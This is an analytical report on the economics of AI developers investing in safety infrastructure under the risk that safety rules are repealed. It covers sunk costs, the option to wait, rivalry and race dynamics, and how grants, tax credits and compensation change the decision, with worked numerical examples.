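# Investment in AI Safety Infrastructure When Safety Rules May Be Rolled Back

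## Safety infrastructure, sunk costs and how rules are withdrawn

AI safety infrastructure means the durable tools, facilities and systems that a developer uses to test, contain, secure, monitor or audit its models. Some of it pays for itself in ordinary business. Developers build other parts mainly because the law requires them to, and legislatures, governments and courts can remove those requirements. Economists have studied how firms invest under policies that may not last, and their reasoning also applies to AI developers.

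Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) faces a law that takes effect in two years. The law will require it to test new models in a facility with no link to outside networks. Construction also takes two years, so the developer has to decide now. If it builds the facility and the law survives, it can keep selling its models. If it builds and the legislature repeals the law in the meantime, it owns a specialised building that it may not need. It could instead wait to see whether the law survives and risk missing the deadline, build something cheaper, or build the facility regardless of the law because it wants one for its own reasons.

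Lead times of this length are realistic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer would need to withstand the most capable state-backed attackers by 2028 or 2029. The draft standard is voluntary and comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. It concentrates on requirements that take years to plan, such as construction and hardware procurement, and says that developers cannot retrofit them at short notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

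### Sunk costs and the two kinds of benefit

A sunk cost is the part of an investment that the investor cannot recover through resale or reuse. Barham and Chavas, writing on agricultural markets, measure it as the investment's original value minus depreciation and its resale or transfer value. Suppose the developer spends $10 million on servers and $10 million on shielding that stops radio signals from leaking out of the building. After a year, each has depreciated by $2 million. The servers sell for $7 million, so $1 million of their cost is sunk. The shielding has no resale value, so $8 million of its cost is sunk.

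An investment is irreversible when its cost is wholly or largely sunk. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the classic example of a steel plant, which can only make steel. When demand for steel falls, the plant loses value, and the other steel companies that might buy it face the same fall in demand. The problem is worse for the isolated testing facility. Its most likely buyers are other frontier developers, and the repeal that leaves one developer with a surplus facility also removes the others' legal reason to want it. Pindyck adds that spending on staff can also be partly irreversible, because hiring, training and firing are expensive. This matters for security work, where a developer may spend months vetting each person.

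Whether the developer regrets the outlay depends on the facility's private and rule-dependent benefits. The private benefit is what the investment earns with or without the rule. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formally models one source of this benefit. Businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay higher access fees for a safer one. In the paper's model, competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's safety spending. This result rests on simplified mathematical forms that may not match real markets, but the mechanism is plausible. The rule-dependent benefit is what the investment earns only while the rule stands, such as revenue the developer would otherwise lose under a ban on selling untested models.

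The same asset usually protects a company and helps it comply with safety rules. A logging system that records who opened a file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may catch a thief and also satisfy an inspector. Private benefits are hard to price, though, when the harm is rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so a finance department has no public record of losses to compare with the price of a hardened building. Safety research has further drawbacks as a private investment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that such research is mostly intangible, that its costs are fixed and upfront, and that much of its benefit goes to rivals who paid nothing.

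### How sunk each kind of tool is

Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* provides the best general evidence on resale. They collected the liquidation values that American companies reported in bankruptcy filings between 2000 and 2018. In the average industry, plant and equipment would fetch 35 per cent of net book value, ranging from over 60 per cent in transport services to under 10 per cent in personal services. Recovery was lower where assets were hard to move, customised, or quick to wear out, and these three attributes explained nearly 40 per cent of the variation between industries. Kermani and Ma also found that uncertainty depresses investment more where resale values are low, and that the estimated effect disappears where a firm could recover the whole cost. A developer that could sell its facility at cost after a repeal would therefore have little reason to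 hesitate to invest.

No developer appears to publish resale values for safety tools, so the ranking below is an inference from those three attributes. It runs from least to most sunk.

| Tool | What the developer can resell or reuse | What is sunk | What makes it obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test cluster | Chips, servers, ordinary network equipment | Isolation work, cabling, certification | New chip generations, every year or two |
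| Monitoring and logging systems | Storage; software useful to the in-house security team | Integration with the firm's own systems; records that only a regulator wants | Changes to the firm's products and software |
| Incident-reporting systems | Case database, response staff | Legal forms, procedures, training | A new legal definition of an incident |
| Interpretability tools, which help explain how a model reaches its outputs | Methods and code for in-house research | Researchers' time; tools fitted to one model | New model designs |
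| Evaluation suites | Tests of things the developer wants to know anyway | Tests and paperwork written for one legal standard | Models that outgrow the tests |
| Hardware that verifies how chips are used | The chips themselves | Design work, much of it at the chip maker | Each new chip design |
| Hardened data-centre security | Movable equipment such as network encryptors | Shielding, secure entrances, the vetting programme | Slow for the walls, faster for power and cooling |

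The size of an investment matters as well as the share of it that is sunk. A small evaluation suite can be almost wholly sunk and still cost less than the unrecoverable part of a large building.

Chips have the most disputed resale value of any part of the outlay. The large cloud companies write their hardware off over five or six years, but the analyst Brightman argued that its economic life is nearer three, after which revenue no longer covers the costs of owning and running it (Fortune, 2026). *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), on Princeton's CITP Blog, doubts that second-hand buyers could absorb the supply of used chips, because most businesses rent computing power and a newer chip that does more work per watt can make an older one uneconomic to run.

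Prices have instead risen in 2026. *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！* (2026), published in September by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data that put the resale value of Nvidia's B200 chip a year after launch at 58 per cent above its original price. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by the venture capital firm a16z in which rents for every chip it tracked were 9 to 143 per cent above what steady depreciation over six years would imply. These prices reflect a shortage, and some of the people who publicise them have money in the industry. The Princeton argument was about a glut, which has not happened. For a developer worried about repeal, however, the cause of the price matters more than its level. Demand for general-purpose chips hardly depends on a safety rule, so a repeal would barely change their resale value,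 and the developer could also move them to other work.

Security features built into a facility are hard to move, and an ordinary tenant would pay little extra for them. The facilities that Thiergart and colleagues describe have radio-frequency shielding, protected cabling, and double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in. The systems that hold the most sensitive model weights must each sit in a single physical facility. A building can also become obsolete while it is still structurally sound. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, older halls supply roughly 20 kilowatts to each rack of servers, while Nvidia's current racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, so the halls would have to be rebuilt to house them. A test facility designed around today's racks may need similar rebuilding for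 later ones.

Public cost figures for safety tools are scarce. The closest reliable figure is for an ordinary data centre with no special security. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a one-gigawatt American site costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, including power, staff, maintenance and capital costs spread over the life of the equipment. An earlier version of the model, for a 100-megawatt site with older servers, gave $10.8 million. At those rates a five-megawatt test cluster would cost about $42 million to $54 million a year, and probably more, since small sites lack economies of scale. The one-gigawatt site would cost about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment took seven years to become obsolete, and about $13 billion if it took three.

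It is unclear how much hardened security adds to such a bill. Nuclear power offers a loose comparison, because its quality-assurance rules raise the price of even common materials. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that this premium makes up 23 per cent of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41 per cent of the cost of steel. Those percentages should not be applied to data centres, but they suggest that a rule can be expensive even when it requires nothing unusual.

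Evaluation suites and interpretability tools have almost no resale market, and they age quickly because the underlying science is young. Trout dates serious work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks to 2020, and the science of testing models for dangerous capabilities to a few years after that. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems should increasingly be able to run evaluations, help interpret other models and compile the reports that regulators want, which would make this work cheaper. A developer that expects its evaluation costs to fall a lot has a reason to postpone the work even if the rule is in no danger of being withdrawn. That reason does not apply to guards, walls and entrances, because AI systems cannot guard a building.

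Much of the sunk cost of verification hardware falls on the chip maker rather than the AI developer. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can prove their identity and run only authorised code. They note that such features take years to develop and that a developer has to approach the chip maker before the design is final. The developer can resell the finished chips, but the chip maker cannot recover its design costs if demand for verification disappears, so it may be more cautious.

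Their task force also aims to let a developer switch on the full level of security within six months of choosing to. Early spending on the slow items would therefore keep that choice open, while a developer that waits on everything may no longer have it in 2028. This complicates the usual argument for postponing an irreversible investment until more is known about the rule.

### The forms of rollback

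Rollback is the repeal, postponement, weakening or non-enforcement of a safety rule. The repeal probability is the developer's estimate of the chance that the rule will be withdrawn within a stated period. A single probability can be misleading because some forms of rollback reduce the rule-dependent benefit more than others.

Repeal ends that benefit, but a mothballed facility keeps some value because a later legislature can restore the rule. Postponement is also costly for equipment that ages fast. If servers with an economic life of three years are ready on the original date and the legislature then delays the rule by two years, the rule covers only the last year of their life.

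Narrowing a rule keeps it in force but applies it to fewer cases. O'Keefe and Frazier describe several AI laws that apply only to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. If a legislature raises that number, nothing changes for the largest developers, but for those just above the old threshold the change can amount to repeal.

Under non-enforcement, the law stays in place but the regulator stops inspecting or fining. A developer that skips the facility then saves money but still faces some legal risk, since the next government can resume enforcement and may be able to pursue past breaches. Annulment by a court depends more on legal argument than on elections. It can come midway through a government's term, and a higher court can reverse it.

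Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Its effect on an investment depends on what replaces the state rule. If the federal statute contains a similar testing duty, the facility keeps its legal use. If the statute only forbids states from regulating, the facility's only remaining value is its private benefit.

A rule's legal form affects how likely it is to be withdrawn. An American president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing another one, even on the first day in office. Repealing a federal statute requires a new act passed by both houses of Congress, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Agency regulations usually fall in between, because the agency has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. A statute therefore comes closest to a credible commitment, a promise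 about future policy that investors believe because breaking it would be difficult or damaging. Governments can also soften a change by grandfathering, which lets those who acted under the old rule keep its terms.

### Two other uncertainties

A developer may hesitate to invest because a rule is unclear, even if it doesn't expect the rule to be withdrawn. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* observes that the definition of a serious incident dates from a draft that covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, and that nobody adapted it when legislators added the rules on models. A company that builds a reporting system for its models therefore has to guess which events count. Official guidance can resolve this uncertainty, and a flexible design limits the damage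 from a wrong guess in the meantime, but neither would help a developer whose reporting duty was withdrawn.

Developers may also worry that a stricter rule is coming, which can either raise or lower investment. A developer that expects tougher standards may build above the present minimum to avoid paying twice, or it may hold back because the future standard could make today's facility inadequate. In nuclear power, O'Keefe and Frazier attribute a large share of the rise in costs to safety rules that grew and kept changing. A survey of developers might record both fear of repeal and fear of tightening as "regulatory uncertainty", but they call for opposite remedies. A promise never to weaken the rule would reassure a developer that fears repeal but would not help one that fears having to rebuild.

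## How a developer decides when a safety rule may be repealed

### What the facility is worth today

Suppose the isolated test facility costs $100 million, all of it sunk. Each year it yields a private benefit of $4 million and a rule-dependent benefit of $12 million. The developer discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, so it values $110 due in a year at $100 today. These figures are illustrative.

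An income that arrives every year for ever is worth its annual amount divided by the discount rate, so the private benefit is worth $4 million / 0.10, or $40 million. The same division would overstate the rule-dependent benefit, which stops when the legislature repeals the rule. If the risk of repeal is the same every year, the value of building now is

V = b/r + B/(r + λ) − I

where b is the private benefit, B the rule-dependent benefit, r the discount rate, λ the yearly repeal rate and I the sunk cost. The repeal rate works like an addition to the discount rate, but only for the income that depends on the rule.

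With no risk of repeal, V is 40 + 120 − 100, or $60 million. A repeal rate of 5 per cent a year cuts V to $20 million, and a rate of 10 per cent cuts it to zero. Above that rate, the developer loses money by building. A rule with a 10 per cent repeal rate lasts ten years on average, so a developer can reasonably refuse to build even when it expects the rule to last most of a decade.

Repeal risk reduces the rule-dependent benefit by a share equal to λ/(r + λ), which is a third at a repeal rate of 5 per cent and half at 10 per cent. A tax that took the same share of the benefit would discourage the developer just as much. Rodrik (1989) made this comparison for economic reforms in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, arguing that even moderate uncertainty about policy can act as "a hefty tax on investment" and that a sensible reform may do harm if investors doubt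 that it will last.

The developer will accept a much higher risk of repeal when the private benefit is larger. With no private benefit, it would build only if the repeal rate were below 2 per cent. At $4 million a year the limit is 10 per cent, and at $8 million it is 50 per cent. At $10 million the facility pays for itself, so the developer would build whatever the risk of repeal. Because private benefits are hard to measure, two developers who expect the same repeal rate could reach opposite decisions.

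### Obsolescence and resale

Few safety tools last for ever. If a tool's usefulness declines at a rate δ each year, the formula becomes

V = b/(r + δ) + B/(r + δ + λ) − I

and the share of the rule-dependent benefit lost to repeal risk falls to λ/(r + δ + λ). At a repeal rate of 10 per cent, a building that never ages loses half of that benefit, while a tool that ages at 40 per cent a year loses a sixth. The fast-ageing tool earns most of its income before repeal is likely. It also has to earn much more per year to justify the same price. The table compares two $100 million investments that would be equally valuable if the rule were certain to stay.

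| | Building (δ = 0) | Fast-ageing tool (δ = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit at the start, per year | $4m | $20m |
| Rule-dependent benefit at the start, per year | $12m | $60m |
| V with no repeal risk | $60m | $60m |
| V at a repeal rate of 10% | $0 | $40m |
| Repeal rate above which building loses money | 10% | 50% |
| Share of rule-dependent benefit lost if the rule starts two years late | 18% | 63% |

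The ranking reverses in the last row, so a developer whose tool ages quickly should worry more about postponement than about a small yearly risk of repeal.

Resale value matters only if it exceeds what the facility is worth to its owner after repeal. In the example, the developer could keep the facility for its private benefit, worth $40 million. At Kermani and Ma's average recovery rate for plant and equipment, 35 per cent, a sale would bring in $35 million, so the developer would not sell and the resale market would not affect its decision. If it could sell the facility for $70 million after repeal, it could accept a repeal rate of 20 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

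### The option to wait

The formula compares building now with never building. The developer can also wait, and has a reason to if the uncertainty will soon end. Suppose that in a year a new legislature will either repeal the rule for good or make it permanent, and that the developer puts the chance of repeal at 30 per cent. The rule stays in force until then, and benefits arrive at the end of each year.

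| Building now | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cost | −100.0 |
| Private benefit: 4 / 0.10 | 40.0 |
| Rule-dependent benefit in the first year: 12 / 1.10 | 10.9 |
| Rule-dependent benefit afterwards: 0.70 × (12 / 0.10) / 1.10 | 76.4 |
| Total | 27.3 |

Suppose the developer waits. If the legislature makes the rule permanent, the developer builds a facility worth $160 million for $100 million and gains $60 million. If the legislature repeals the rule, the developer does not build, because the private benefit alone is worth only $40 million. Waiting is therefore worth 0.70 × 60 / 1.10, or $38.2 million. The developer waits, even though building now would be profitable.

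| Chance of repeal | Building now ($m) | Waiting ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| 10% | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| 30% | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| 55% | 0.0 | 24.5 |
| 70% | −16.4 | 16.4 |

The developer does better to wait once the chance of repeal exceeds 10 per cent, even though building now loses money on average only above 55 per cent. Between those two figures, an official who looked only at expected profit would wrongly predict that the developer will build. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is the standard textbook on this problem. An investor who can wait holds something like a financial option and gives it up by investing, so the project has to earn enough to cover the value of that option as well as its own cost.

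Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, described the choice of when to invest as a trade-off between the extra returns from acting early and the information gained by waiting. In the working paper of the same title, Bernanke (1980) wrote that an investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the investment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

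The rule reproduces the 10 per cent threshold. A year's delay costs the developer $16 million in benefits and saves it $10 million in interest on the outlay, a net cost of $6 million. If the developer builds and the safety rule is then repealed, it owns a facility that cost $100 million and is worth $40 million, a loss of $60 million. A 30 per cent chance of losing $60 million is an expected loss of $18 million, three times the cost of delay. The expected loss equals the cost of delay when the chance of repeal is 6/60, or 10 per cent.

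The choice between building now and waiting does not depend on how much the developer gains if the rule survives, a result Bernanke called the bad news principle. Suppose a permanent rule were worth $24 million a year to the developer instead of $12 million. Building now and waiting would both become $76.4 million more valuable, so waiting would still be worth $10.9 million more. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, explains that the investor collects the income that follows good news whether it invests now or waits, so that income cancels out of the comparison. He also shows that the principle extends beyond two periods to profits that move up or down a step each year with no end date. A regulation that reduces only very high profits therefore does not change when the investor invests.

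Legislators who want developers to build early therefore gain little by promising that the rule will be more valuable later. They can instead make delay more expensive or reduce the loss after repeal, as an up-front grant does. If the developer could sell the facility for $80 million after repeal, the loss would fall from $60 million to $20 million and the threshold would rise from 10 to 30 per cent.

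Bernanke doubted that second-hand markets would help investors as a group, for much the same reason as Pindyck in the case of the steel plant. He made an exception for cases where people disagree about what counts as bad news. A bank that wanted to buy a secure computing site for its own reasons would fit this exception, because the repeal of an AI testing rule would not affect the bank.

### Steady risks and dated risks

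The threshold was 10 per cent both for the steady yearly risk and for the single decision a year away, because in each case a year of ownership earns $6 million more than the interest on the outlay and exposes the developer to a possible loss of $60 million. Above that threshold, a developer facing a steady risk never builds, because it will face the same choice next year. With a known decision date, it waits and builds if the rule survives.

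Timing can therefore matter more than the total chance of repeal. The developer builds at once if the repeal rate is 5 per cent a year, which adds up to roughly a 30 per cent chance over seven years, but waits if the whole 30 per cent falls in the coming year. Bernanke made the general point that uncertainty affects the timing of an investment only if it is likely to shrink soon. An approaching election or court ruling can delay a project that a vaguer and longer-lasting threat would not.

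Bernanke's main example was an economy that imports energy after its suppliers have formed a cartel. At first, investors expect the cartel to collapse and keep buying machines that use a lot of energy. As the cartel survives, they become unsure which kind of machine to buy and stop investing, even though either kind would earn a positive return. Once the cartel looks permanent, they spend their accumulated funds on energy-saving machines. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, found a similar pattern in a model of a one-time tax change, where firms stop investing until they know the new tax and then take up the shelved projects. A pause in spending on safety tools before a vote would therefore be weak evidence that developers had abandoned them.

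The measured effects of uncertainty are smaller than some of these examples might suggest. In *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment*, Pindyck and Solimano compared developing and industrialised countries and found that volatile returns on capital affected investment in the direction the theory predicts. The effect was moderate and was largest in developing countries. However, they studied uncertainty about returns in general, and a single legal decision that determines most of a facility's income could matter more.

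### Building a little at a time

In the example, the developer has to buy the whole facility at once. Fuss and colleagues (2008) and Yang and colleagues (2008) made the same assumption about power companies considering carbon capture equipment. *Random Carbon Tax Policy and Investment into Emission Abatement Technologies* (Colaneri, Frey and Köck, 2024) summarises their models. In these models, the government announces on a known date whether carbon pricing will continue, the companies know the odds in advance, and construction takes no time. The companies do best to wait for the announcement, and ordinary movements in electricity and carbon prices have very little influence on their decision.

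Colaneri and colleagues studied an electricity producer that can invest gradually but cannot reverse an investment. Its transaction cost rises with the square of the rate of investment. In one version, the producer runs a fossil-fuel plant for 15 years and can fit filters that become worthless when the plant closes. A carbon tax switches between zero and a high level at random moments, so the producer has no announcement to wait for.

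When the tax starts at zero and may rise, the producer starts installing filters before it owes anything. If it waited for the rise, it would have to buy filters quickly, which is expensive. Colaneri and colleagues describe this early spending as a hedge against high future taxes. When the tax starts high and may be reversed, the producer invests quickly at first, then slows or stops as soon as the tax falls.

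The possibility of reversal still reduces investment. Colaneri and colleagues compared random taxes with fully predictable ones with the same average level. They also gave some producers mistaken beliefs. One type thought a tax rise was a fifth as likely as it really was, and another thought a reversal was twice as likely as it really was. The table gives average emissions after 15 years, in the model's units, when rapid investment is expensive.

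| | Predictable tax | Random tax | Random tax, producer doubts the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax may rise | 6.38 | 7.31 | 10.20 |
| High tax may be reversed | 6.52 | 7.83 | 9.23 |

In the reversal case, randomness raised emissions by 20 per cent, and exaggerated fear of reversal added another 18 per cent even though the probabilities of a tax change were the same. A government that intends to keep its rule can therefore lose investment because companies doubt that it will. These percentages should not be applied to AI, since Colaneri and colleagues did not calibrate the filters to any real technology.

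In a second version of the model, the producer can build green power plants, which have no fuel costs and are worth having even without a carbon tax. This closely parallels the private benefit of safety infrastructure. Randomness in the tax affected investment much less in this version. With no tax rebate, average green investment after 15 years was about 4 per cent lower under a reversible tax than under a predictable one. Where the tax could only rise, investment after ten years was marginally higher under random taxes. Doubts about whether a safety rule will last should likewise have less effect on a logging system that the developer wants anyway than on a facility it would build only for the regulator.

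The results change again for a producer that prepares for the worst. Colaneri and colleagues model it as playing a game against an imaginary opponent, who picks the most damaging tax from a plausible range but is penalized for straying far from the expected level. Since the producer pays the tax, the most damaging choice is usually a high one. Greater uncertainty lets the opponent choose a higher tax, so the producer invests more. The effect of a tax rebate also reverses, from encouraging investment when producers know the odds to reducing it when they plan for the worst.

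A cautious AI developer would behave the same way only if strict enforcement were its worst case, which is plausible for a company that could lose access to a large market. For a company that has already built the facility and hopes to profit from rivals' failure to comply, the worst case is repeal, and the same caution would make it hold back. Colaneri and colleagues suspect that the version with known odds is more relevant to climate policy, but they do not claim to know which reasoning real investors use.

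Their hedging result concerns rules that may arrive or tighten, so it fits an AI law that a legislature has passed but has not yet taken effect. The result also depends on the cost of hurrying. Suppose a developer that has not started work by the end of the year will miss the legal deadline and lose $12 million if the rule survives. The chance of repeal above which the developer prefers waiting to building the whole facility then rises from 10 to 25 per cent. At 30 per cent it would still rather wait, but the value of waiting falls from $38.2 million to $30.5 million.

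The developer can do better by splitting the project. If spending $10 million now on design and site work is enough to meet the deadline, it can decide on the other $90 million after the vote. This plan is worth 0.70 × (160 − 90) / 1.10 − 10, or $34.5 million, which is more than either waiting or building everything now. Thiergart and colleagues similarly recommend that developers start early on the items that take years. The approach works only if the early stage is cheap compared with the rest. If the developer must do most of the construction before it can meet any deadline, it again has to choose between waiting and building everything now.

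### Renting and flexible designs

A developer can comply by renting a facility, if one is available. Renting for the year in which the rule's future is undecided would give the developer that year's $16 million of benefits and still let it decide later whether to build. Renting would therefore be better than waiting if the rent were below $16 million.

The owner of the building still faces the risk of repeal. Suppose the owner pays $100 million for the facility and could get only $40 million for it from the developer after repeal. The owner would need $28 million in rent, with $10 million to cover a year's interest and $18 million to cover a 30 per cent chance of losing $60 million. That is more than the developer would pay. If other uses kept the building's value at $80 million after repeal, the rent would fall to $16 million, and a deal would be possible if the building kept any more of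 its value. Renting therefore suits general-purpose computing equipment better than a shielded hall. A rented site may also fail to meet a rule that requires the developer to control the building.

The developer could also build a flexible facility. Bernanke suggested extending his theory to the choice between flexible technologies and cheaper ones with a single use. If a modular facility could move to other work after repeal without losing any value, building it now would be worth $43.6 million before subtracting its extra cost, compared with $38.2 million for waiting with an ordinary design. The developer would pay at most about $5 million more for the modular version, because waiting already protects the developer from most of the damage from repeal. If missing the deadline costs $12 million, that limit rises to about $9 million, above which building in stages is better.

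### Rivals and the race to deploy

Now suppose the developer builds the facility while a rival waits. If the legislature repeals the rule, the developer has lost $60 million, while the rival can spend the same amount on chips or researchers. If the rule survives, the rival may be unable to release new models until it complies, and the developer can win its customers. Competition can therefore discourage or encourage early compliance, depending on how strictly the rule controls market access.

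The late penalty from the earlier example can represent those lost customers. If the penalty is $12 million, the developer builds now unless the chance of repeal exceeds 25 per cent. If it is $60 million, being late would wipe out the whole gain from building after the vote, so a developer with this much fear of falling behind gains nothing by waiting. It then builds now whenever doing so has a positive expected value, which is the case until the chance of repeal reaches 55 per cent.

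Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a more drastic argument about the race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that could do all human cognitive work. In his model, two players each decide whether to deploy first. If the system is safe, the first to deploy takes most or all of the prize. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it. The harm from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether a player goes first or second, so it does not affect that choice.

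Let I be the cost of deploying, π the probability that the system is safe, D the damage to each player from a catastrophe and S the share of the prize that goes to the second player. A player prefers going first to going second once the prize exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). Deployment has a positive expected value only once the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose.

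Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, a catastrophe does 100 in damage to each player, and the second player gets nothing. Players then race once the prize is worth 20, but deployment brings an expected gain only when the prize is worth more than 120. If the damage doubles to 200, players still race at 20, but the prize must exceed 220 for an expected gain. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which players race at an expected loss. Tan concludes that waiting is worth effectively nothing to a player that would suffer the catastrophe anyway.

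The conclusion depends heavily on how little the second player receives. If its share is 40 per cent, the prize at which players start to race rises from 20 to 100, and with an equal split they do not race at all. Earlier work on patent races, which Tan discusses, also found that firms may all hold back when uncertainty is great enough, even if the winner takes everything. Tan also describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable when the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their players choose before the race begins, while his are already in it. Tan has not measured how quickly the option to wait loses its value, because he leaves pricing it explicitly to future research.

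Tan's argument does not apply directly to safety spending, because delaying deployment is different from delaying an investment in safety. In Tan's model, a player that delays deployment gains time for safety research, which makes the system more likely to be safe. The model does not include safety equipment as a separate investment. A developer that waits until after a vote to build a test facility avoids committing money it could not recover. If safety work slows deployment, pressure to deploy first gives the developer a reason to do less of it, and the developer may become more willing to postpone the facility even as it speeds up the rest of its business.

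The argument does apply where the law makes the facility a condition of release. A developer that wants to deploy first then has a reason to build quickly, because any delay in construction could delay its release. This holds only while developers believe the regulator will enforce the condition. If they expect the legislature to repeal it before anyone is ready to deploy, racing gives them no reason to build the facility.

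A developer's choice can also depend on how safe it thinks its rivals' systems are. Tan shows that a player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra motive to go first, and that this motive grows with the size of the catastrophe. That belief could encourage spending on safety, since the player needs some reason to hold it, but it also encourages the player to deploy before its safety work is finished.

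Equipment that verifies what rivals are doing could restore some of the value of waiting. An earlier draft of *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argued that a leader would slow down if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from being able to deploy. When both are close to deployment, the same information could prompt the slower developer to rush out an unsafe system. Verification hardware would therefore be most useful early in a race, but chip makers need years to design it.

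Tan also proposes making the player that deploys first legally liable for the damage. Only that player would pay, so the liability does not cancel out. In his two-player model, the liability closes the suicide region once it reaches twice the damage to each player. If liability survived the repeal of a testing rule, it would also give the developer another reason to avoid accidents, which would add to the private benefit of a test facility.

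## How grants, tax credits and shared facilities change the decision

In the worked example, waiting is worth $38.2 million to the developer and building now is worth $27.3 million, so the developer prefers to wait. A government that wants the facility built this year therefore has to close the $10.9 million gap. The cost of doing so depends on how long the support is available and whether the payments continue after a repeal.

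### Three subsidies for the same facility

Suppose the government offers an up-front grant to a developer that builds this year, but no grant for building next year. The developer keeps the money even if the legislature later repeals the rule. The grant raises the value of building now without changing the value of waiting. A grant of $10.9 million makes the two equal, and with any larger grant the developer builds now.

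Now suppose the same grant, G, will still be available next year. Building now is worth 27.3 + G. Waiting is worth 0.70 × (60 + G) / 1.10, or 38.2 + 0.636G, because a developer that waits also collects the grant if the rule survives. The two are equal when 0.364G = 10.9, so the grant has to be $30 million. Each grant dollar raises the value of waiting by 64 cents, so it improves the case for building now by only 36 cents.

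A yearly subsidy costs even more if it ends when the rule does. Suppose the government pays a facility's owner a fixed sum at the end of each year the rule stands. By the bad news principle, payments after the vote do not affect the choice between building now and waiting, so only the first year's payment rewards early building. That payment's value today is the yearly sum divided by 1.10, so the sum must be $12 million for the payment to be worth $10.9 million today.

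The government cannot stop paying after the first year, though, because it has promised to pay for as long as the rule lasts. The first payment is worth 12 / 1.10, or $10.9 million. The later ones are worth 0.70 × (12 / 0.10) / 1.10, or $76.4 million. The expected cost is $87.3 million, eight times that of the one-year grant, which leads to the same decision.

The government could replace the $10.9 million grant with either of two payments of the same present value. It could pay the developer $1.1 million a year forever, whatever happens to the rule, provided the developer builds this year. Or it could pay nothing now and promise $40 million in a year's time if the legislature repeals the rule. At a 30 per cent chance of repeal, this promise is worth 0.30 × $40 million / 1.10, or $10.9 million.

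| Support | Amount needed | Expected cost today | After a repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for building this year only | $10.9m | $10.9m | Developer keeps it |
| Grant also on offer next year | $30m | $30m | Developer keeps it |
| Yearly payment that ends with the rule | $12m a year | $87.3m | Payments stop |
| Permanent yearly payment, for this year's builders only | $1.1m a year | $10.9m | Payments continue |
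| Compensation for repeal, for this year's builders only | $40m | $10.9m | Government pays |

If the subsidy is a payment that ends with the rule, the developer bears all of the repeal risk, because a repeal takes away both the subsidy and the benefit that depends on the rule. A one-year grant shifts a little of the risk to taxpayers, but the developer still puts $89.1 million of its own money into a facility that will be worth $40 million after a repeal. Compensation shifts the most risk, covering $40 million of the $60 million loss, and costs taxpayers nothing if the rule survives.

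The legislature that repeals the rule may also cancel the compensation. A signed contract would make this harder, and a grant paid upfront avoids the problem. A government that developers don't trust to keep its promises will therefore get more from a grant than from any scheme of later payments.

The official who sets the grant also has to guess how likely the developer thinks repeal is. A developer that puts the chance at 10 per cent or below builds without help. The one-year grant has to be $5.5 million if the developer puts the chance at 20 per cent, and $21.8 million at 50 per cent. A firm deadline reduces the grant needed. If missing the deadline would cost the developer $12 million, as in the earlier variant, $3.3 million is enough at a 30 per cent chance of repeal.

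### Credits that come and go

A subsidy that may end next year gives the developer a reason to invest sooner. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1999) compares two models of tax uncertainty. In one, tax policy changes continuously in small random steps. In the other, it jumps at random moments, as when one legislature enacts an investment tax credit and the next removes it. When policy jumps, firms that think a switch is more likely gain less by delaying, and they may invest sooner as uncertainty rises.

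The worked example produces the same effect. Suppose a tax credit pays a quarter of the facility's cost, or $25 million. If the credit is certain to remain next year, building now is worth $52.3 million and waiting is worth $54.1 million, so the developer waits. If there is a one-in-five chance that the credit will disappear within the year, the value of waiting falls to $50.9 million, so the developer builds now.

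This looks like the opposite of the pause in investment that Stokey found before a tax change. The responses differ because a firm that waits may lose a credit available today, while a firm that faces an unknown future tax mostly gains information by waiting.

A tax credit that has been proposed but not yet enacted can have the opposite effect and delay investment. A developer that puts the chance of repeal at 5 per cent would build now without any support, since building is worth $54.5 million and waiting $51.8 million. If it also expects a 20 per cent chance of a $25 million credit next year, the value of waiting rises to $56.1 million. Campaigning for a safety credit could therefore delay spending that was about to happen. A legislature can prevent this by backdating the credit to the day it was first proposed.

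This doesn't justify erratic tax credits as a policy. They speed up purchases that a firm can make quickly, but a facility that takes two years to build may not qualify before the credit ends. A government that repeatedly introduces and withdraws credits may also lead developers to expect it to do the same with its safety rules.

### When to fix support in advance

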